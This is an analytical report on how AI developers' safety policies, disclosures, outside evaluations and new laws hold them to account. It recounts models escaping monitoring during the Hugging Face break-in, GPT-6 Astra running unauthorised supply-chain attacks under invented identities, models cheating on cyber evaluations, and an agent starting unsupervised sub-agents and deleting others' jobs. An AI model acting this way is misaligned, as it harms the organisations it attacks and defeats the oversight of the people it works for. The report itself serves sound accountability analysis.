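Karnofsky agreed with much of this, but in his view the main purpose of the change was to correct flaws in the policy's design. He did not think that current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he said that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect.

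One flaw in Anthropic's old policy was that its goals for the next safety levels were out of reach. Readers generally took the policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights against state-backed thieves once its models reached the higher thresholds, which its leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar. He found that these goals motivated people less than the earlier ones had. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

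Karnofsky also thought a pause would probably come at the wrong moment. A company can go a long time without being able to show others either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that halting development without it would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He thought a company in the lead was better placed to propose that everyone slow down, just as a chess player with the better position can more credibly offer a draw.

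Karnofsky could imagine circumstances that would justify pausing alone, but they depended on the politics and evidence of the time, and he had little confidence that anyone could write them down in advance. This is a reasonable objection to a rigid trigger, but without written conditions, outsiders cannot tell beforehand what would make Anthropic stop, or show afterwards that it should have.

### The marginal-risk argument in numbers

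The case for continuing depends heavily on marginal risk, the amount that one developer adds to the danger from all of them. If three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9%

If one of them stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.98^2 ≈ 4.0%

One company's decision therefore removes about a third of the risk. For a disaster that would kill a million people, expected deaths fall by about 19,000, so the company's contribution is marginal in the economist's sense of "additional", but it isn't small.

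When one company pauses, total risk may not fall if the remaining companies take over its work. They could hire its researchers, serve its customers and release models sooner. If three companies each pose an independent 2% risk, the total is about 5.9%. If one stops and the risk from each of the other two rises to 3%, the total is 1 − 0.97^2, which is still about 5.9%. Stopping can increase the total if the company that stops was the most careful. With risks of 1%, 2.5% and 2.5%, the total also starts at about 5.9%. If the careful company stops and the risk from each of the others rises to 3.3%, the total becomes about 6.5%.

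The developers' risks may also not be independent. If all three use a training method with the same hidden flaw, they might all fail under the same conditions. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail or none do, the total risk is 2% whether there are three developers or two, so one company leaving would not reduce it.

A pause differs from leaving because the developer returns, perhaps with better safeguards. If three developers each pose a 2% risk, the total is 5.9%, and it falls to 4.9% if one of them pauses and halves its own risk to 1%. But if the other two hurry in response and the risk from each rises to 2.5%, the total returns to 5.9%. The argument therefore depends on how competitors respond, which Anthropic did not estimate in version 3.0.

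Every developer can reason this way. Each may expect the other two to replace its work, so none of them stops, even though stopping together would remove the whole 5.9%. This reasoning may explain why one company continues, but it is no reason to think the total risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause that applied if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the first part of his critique, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was now willing to cross a threshold before anyone else. The first company to build a model with a dangerous ability contributes nearly all of the risk from that ability until a competitor catches up. Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead would cover this situation if the lead were large, but not if it were a few weeks or months.

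### What people had relied on

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before having to act on it, but still considered it a broken promise. People had decided whether to support or join the company partly based on that promise, and he thought the reversal would make trust between companies and governments harder to build.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to him, some said the company was ready to pause if it could not defend itself against state-backed hackers. When someone complained that the policy's first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it showed where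 the lines were, not that they would never move.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supported the new version but accepted much of the criticism. He said the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and said he was among those who had acted poorly.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, pointed to a harm that an apology cannot undo. He argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Thomas replied that the purpose had been to make binding rules more likely by showing that the commitments worked. He added that the trial had at least shown, before anyone put precise thresholds into law, how hard they are to write years ahead. Nobody can know whether governments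 would have acted sooner without the voluntary promises.

Other companies could also take the change as permission to weaken their own promises. GovAI worried about this because many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might drop commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Mowshowitz expected the change to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI still paused some training that summer, although its framework did not require it to.

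Anthropic also gave up a way of warning the world. Because pausing is expensive, it shows that a company believes the danger is real, whereas a worrying report costs little to publish. In the payoff table, a developer loses $4 billion by slowing down alone, which would be hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt. GovAI thought a pause could have prompted others to act together, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not get the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

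Karnofsky answered that a warning works only if people believe it, and that they would not believe one based on ambiguous tests. This is a strong objection to an early pause, but it is weaker once there is evidence outsiders can understand, such as models breaking into other companies' computers. A developer could have made its promise to pause conditional on such evidence.

### An honest promise and a broken one

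Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but became more positive after studying it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

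Habryka reached a similar conclusion, though he was angry at how Anthropic had presented the old policy. He thought that the policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. These views are compatible, because a company can be right to withdraw a promise and still deserve less trust the next time it makes one.

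Choosing an honest weaker promise makes sense if the stronger one was certain to fail. But Anthropic could decide whether to keep the stronger promise, so predicting that it would break it was different from discovering that a safeguard was technically impossible. Anthropic had good grounds for saying that it could not protect its weights against every state, but it could stop a training run. It was unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping in every case that the old policy covered.

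Anthropic had options between promising an unlimited pause and promising no pause. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could also have promised a pause of fixed length, such as two months after a serious incident. This would have limited the business it could lose, while still giving it time to investigate and sending a costly signal to others.

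The dispute returned in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed.

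The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described a disconnect between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. The charges, as summarised in Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), included dropping the promise to pause alone, lobbying to weaken safety bills, and presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some researchers who want AI development to stop signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. People with such different views could agree that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved without agreeing that it should have paused. The statement also accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened" its safety pledges, which is a poor description of the February change because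 the company announced and explained it publicly. The charge about investors is harder to dismiss, because slowing AI research will cost a company more if it has sold shares on the promise of speeding that research up.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for laws to control the pace of AI. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but was convinced that the industry had to slow down. He defended Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He acknowledged that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe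 that it could not build AI safely, but he did not specify a threshold, a test or who would decide.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

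*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The rise is evidence against the assumption that any pause taken alone is ruinous, though share prices move for many reasons and investors might react differently to a delay of a year. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks is short by that standard, and the delay may not have cost the company much, given that its shares rose.

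## Checking the developer from outside

Outsiders who want to judge whether a developer kept its word have to rely mainly on documents the developer wrote. Some promises are easy to check this way. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August, less than six months after the promise took effect. The next one is due by mid-February 2027.

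Outsiders can check most other promises only in part.

| Promise | What public documents show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| To report on time | Publication dates | Whether an unreleased model should have prompted an earlier report |
| To test for dangerous abilities | Names of tests, scores, and the marks that would cause concern | How hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's full ability |
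| To apply safeguards | A description of each safeguard and some test results | Whether the safeguard was running everywhere it should have been |
| To weigh the evidence before deciding | Who decided, and the reasons they published | Objections from staff, and evidence the company redacted |

A reader cannot tell from a low score whether the model was weak or the evaluators made little effort. Details that look minor can also affect the score. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. A published score therefore means little without the limit that applied.

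Unreleased models are even harder to check. Anthropic's policy requires it to cover such a model in a Risk Report only if it has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Models that meet this condition include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Outsiders cannot dispute Anthropic's determination if they don't know the model exists. Mowshowitz counted the existence of Model 2 among the things Anthropic revealed in August without being required to.

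Anthropic has promised to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report and to try to give a brief reason for each. Readers can therefore see where material was removed, but they cannot tell whether it would have changed their conclusions.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on these commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The SaferAI study of safety frameworks instead scored what companies had promised.

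The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54% on that commitment:

17 × 16 / 5 ≈ 54

The low average thus came mostly from companies that had disclosed nothing the researchers could credit. That shows poor accountability but is only weak evidence of poor security. A company might protect its weights well and not disclose how, partly to avoid helping thieves. Another might describe impressive protections that it doesn't fully implement.

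Anthropic's biological safeguards show how large the second kind of error can be. When Wang and colleagues published their study in the summer of 2025, the company's documents carefully described the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The documents did not mention that those classifiers were switched off for tens of thousands of contractors, because Anthropic did not find this out until the following year.

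Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose, without being asked, how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. If others couldn't verify the disclosures, a company could raise its score just by writing more.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company kept a promise, even when both the promise and the company's account of its conduct are public. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyberattack capability, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

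Under OpenAI's framework, the High rating also called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's charge that OpenAI had released the model apparently without these safeguards. The charge mattered legally because a California law in force since January requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

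OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, the company had said the extra safeguards were needed only when a High cyberattack rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

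The two sides first disagreed about the wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the relevant documents, said it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if it was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI had instead given its interpretation in the same document that announced the result, so nobody can tell whether it would have chosen that interpretation if the model had been more autonomous. That doesn't prove bad faith, since people often notice ambiguities only when a real case arises.

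OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had found none in "proxy evaluations", and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This made OpenAI's conclusion look doubtful, but a high ranking does not show that a model has passed an undefined threshold.

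No neutral body was responsible for interpreting the framework or running a better test, so the Midas Project and OpenAI could each go on claiming to be right. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The break-in showed what was at stake in the February dispute, because one of the models had escaped without the monitoring that such safeguards would normally include. But it involved different models, so it could not show that OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

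### Missing reports and admitted lapses

Allegations that a developer missed a required report tend to face similar problems. In the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview that gentic.news described, Anthropic had to discuss the risks only if it had determined that the model was significantly more capable than those in its last report, so the company judged whether its own duty applied. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework is a clearer case of a missing document, since it apparently remains unpublished.

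A company itself admitted the most serious known lapses. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer could see the traffic. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

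Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to seek dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to plan an attack, though it depends on one model having flagged the right conversations. But Anthropic also took the gap as a sign that its controls were more likely to have others like it.

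The company disclosed several other failures, which Mowshowitz went through one by one:

- During training, the system that assigns rewards could sometimes see the model's written reasoning. This affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Developers read that reasoning to catch deception, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide things. Anthropic had believed more than once that it had removed nearly all such leaks, and then found more.
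- Filters meant to keep transcripts of a deceptive model out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models.
- An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started others that could act without asking permission. Anthropic noticed when the agent deleted other people's jobs.
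- A few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

Someone reading only public documents could not have found any of these problems. Anthropic's staff had full access and still missed some of them for months. An outside check that only compares a company's reports with its promises would therefore pass a company that was mistaken about its own systems.

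One developer's disclosure can prompt another to check its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic began a large review of its old test records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The review found the three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records.

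Ranking developers by the number of failures they admit would be a mistake. The Next Web noted that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the mistakes were bad but no worse than he would have expected. He came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, provided that the company was not leaving out the worst mistakes, which nobody outside it can check.

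### Reviewers with access to confidential evidence

An outside reviewer who can see confidential material fills part of this gap. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most developed example. They began with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from the company's models and was published with an internal review and a separate review by METR.

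METR reviewed two parts of the August 2026 report under quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its method in response to the company's comments. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future.

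For the section on automated research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether any finding depended on the removed information.

The right to disclose redactions, included in the later terms, matters because it at least lets readers know when something is missing. If a developer can veto a review, the public sees only the reviews that the developer allowed, and a favourable one could be the only one of several to be published. Even if the developer never uses the veto, it can influence a reviewer who hopes for access next time.

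These reviews came out 67 and 83 days after the report. In its second review, on 5 November, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By then the models were almost four months old. METR could disagree with Anthropic's verdict, but it had no power to suspend anything during its reviews.

### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Anthropic did not have to commission either of METR's reviews. Its policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

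Redactions count as significant if they remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that redactions are significant. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

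In August Anthropic concluded that none of its models had crossed the research threshold, so even heavy redactions would not have triggered a review, though one redaction may have mattered. Before publication, Anthropic used its model Mythos 5 to compare a section of the draft with the company's internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes, the model rated the section largely faithful but, The Next Web reported, also judged that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment and could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but did not add the account. Mythos 5 was hardly an independent reviewer, but it had access to material that outsiders had not seen.

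On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, which ought to bring its next report under the rule on reviews. But that rule applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and the statement rested on what Anthropic expected from future models. The company could therefore argue that no model covered by the February report is highly capable yet. In its summary of plans for models at this threshold, Anthropic promises Risk Reports "subject to external review" and does not mention redactions, but it adds that the summary creates no separate commitments.

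If a review does take place, Anthropic has set better terms than METR had in October:

- Reviewers need experience with the ways dangerous-capability tests can mislead. Their organisation can have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its income and reputation should not depend entirely on such companies continuing to work with it.
- Every section goes to at least one reviewer, though Anthropic may divide the report among several. It can redact only what the law or its own legal rights require.
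- Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.
- Reviewers also judge whether the public redactions were reasonable.

The outside review still comes after the decision. The company's executives approve the report before the board and the trust see it, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of that. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust see the report, but has not committed to this. The company does not have to act on the reviewer's criticism or recommendations.

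The trust can also demand a review regardless of the model's capability, but it had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic also promises to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could confirm that the required people signed a report, but it would not assess whether their conclusions were correct.

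### Government evaluators

AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States run their own tests, so they depend less on a company's account of its results. They have worked together since 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. That year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyberattack abilities, which they found to be behind those of the leading American models.

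Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the institutes can test one without its developer's permission. They need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release or without safeguards. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But eWeek and ITPro reported that Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before its September release, although METR did get to test the model. Anthropic may have had a safety reason, since it had recently paused outside cyberattack tests after a model misbehaved in one of AISI's. But a developer that can choose its evaluators can also avoid the one most likely to embarrass it.

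The institute has found things that developers missed. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's August report that AISI was much better at finding new ways around the company's safeguards than all of Anthropic's other methods. AISI has also published results that a developer would not have welcomed. On 1 September OpenAI reported that Astra had never attacked the surrounding security systems in simulations designed to tempt it. Four weeks later, AISI published a test in which Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects without authorisation. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model invented identities and submitted malicious code. The tests covered different situations, so both results can be correct, but a reader who had only OpenAI's figure of zero would have thought too well of the model.

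Outside scores need the same scrutiny as a developer's, because government evaluators also make mistakes. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyberattack ability. It had to report its own incident in August, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations, and it has since been rebuilding its test environment.

### The UK institute's test of Astra

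OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattack and released the model two days later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) independently supported that rating on 1 December.

Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is the hardest network the institute has built. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weak path for a model to find. The institute designed it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

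| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The number of runs is small, but perfect results on this scale are still informative. If the runs are independent, 11 successes in a row give this lower 95% bound on GPT-6 Astra's true chance of success, p:

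p = 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.76

GPT-6 Astra therefore probably succeeds on this network at least three times in four, not counting runs that did not finish. Both models also formed and tested their own theories about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in such a test.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That support is limited because nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test also used a single simulated network, whereas part of OpenAI's definition refers to many real ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so it tested what the models could do. It did not test whether OpenAI had been right to consider its protections good enough for a release, which was the more important question for the public.

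The three months are partly due to the time a serious test takes. The institute needed five months to design, build and secure the network. In the meantime OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was faster and cheaper at the same attack. The institute tested a pre-release version of that model from 10 to 13 November. A single run by the older model typically took almost half that long, so evaluators with a few days of access can manage long tests only by running many copies at once.

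Some outside evidence was available sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, has sections on tests by AISI and the research group Apollo Research, but these concern the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Around the same time, the private evaluator Irregular published cyberattack results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63% of the easy ones, up from 14%. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Despite the sharp improvement on the other challenges, a sceptic could have cited the Elite result as a reason to doubt the Critical rating.

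In Astra's case the delay did little harm, because OpenAI had already given the model its highest danger rating and the outside test supported that rating. A delay would matter much more if a developer had wrongly declared a model to be below a threshold, because customers and employees might then use it with weaker safeguards for three months before anyone outside could show the error.

### Employees as a check

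Employees can see things that outsiders cannot, such as unreleased models, how much effort went into a test, and arguments left out of a report. Anthropic lets its staff anonymously report possible breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, protect the person who complained from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on complaints, including those it found groundless.

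It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid someone to criticise a company, in ways that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Any such agreement it offers must leave the person free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

The channel works best for a clear breach, such as a skipped test or a false statement in a report. It is less useful when an employee considers a decision reckless but the policy permits it. The February rewrite increased the number of such decisions by removing the general promise to pause. Employees also couldn't have used the channel to raise many of the lapses in the August report, because nobody had noticed them yet.

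Anthropic's policy names only people inside the company or on its board to receive complaints. If the company confirms a complaint that involves a serious safety risk, it has to tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. The policy does not require it to publish the number of complaints, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff have nothing to report or do not trust the process. An employee who thinks the board has ignored a serious complaint would have to take it to a journalist or the authorities.

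## What laws and government agreements take out of the developer's hands

California's SB 53 (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protected group late in the bill's passage, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so contractors who rate and test models are not covered.

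SB 53 also made a safety framework compulsory for the largest developers. New York has passed a similar law, the European Union has gone further, and six American companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026. The table compares the four as they stood in December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | US: White House Accord |
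|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Must the developer have a framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code. Others must show that they comply in another way. | No, but it agrees to have internal controls |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code | Not applicable |
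| Does the text set the capability thresholds? | No | No | No, but the developer must justify its own | No |
| Must outsiders test or audit? | No | No | Yes under the Code, with two exemptions. The Commission can also demand access. | An outside auditor checks the controls |
| Can the government order a stop? | No | Only for a missing registration | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
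| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

### California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained, or intend to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify where to set a threshold or what a developer must do when a model passes it, so a developer could set very high thresholds and still comply if it described them honestly.

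California had considered stricter rules. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030, but the final law does not. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from the documents developers must publish.

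Developers instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office therefore learns something outsiders usually cannot about the risks of unreleased models, but it must keep the summaries confidential.

Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The definition is so narrow that it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The break-in would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the models exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody.

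Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. In the earlier invented example, a week's delay cost a company $100 million, so a $1 million fine would equal the cost of less than two hours of delay. A company might commit several violations at once, and a public finding that it had broken its word could hurt it more than the fine. But the fine alone would rarely change a decision about a valuable model.

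New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the main differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication. A large developer may not build, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it registers the developer without requiring it to show that a model is safe.

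The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped that rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

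Both state laws could lose force if the federal government acts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

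### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A provider can show that it complies by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to providers whether or not they sign.

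A company that signs the Code divides each relevant risk into tiers, explains why it drew the lines where it did, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Within five business days of confirming its framework, it must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. The company still chooses its thresholds, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

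Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. This is close to a halting rule, but the company writes the criteria for "acceptable". The Code also requires independent external evaluations unless a company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

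Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and model access, require safeguards, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about a release.

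The Commission can also make commitments that a provider offers during talks about a systemic risk legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that offered to keep a training run paused until the run's isolation passed a named test could then be fined for restarting it early.

The European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern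 mit Modell-Rückruf*.

In October, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The requests came after the summer's break-ins, and after the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

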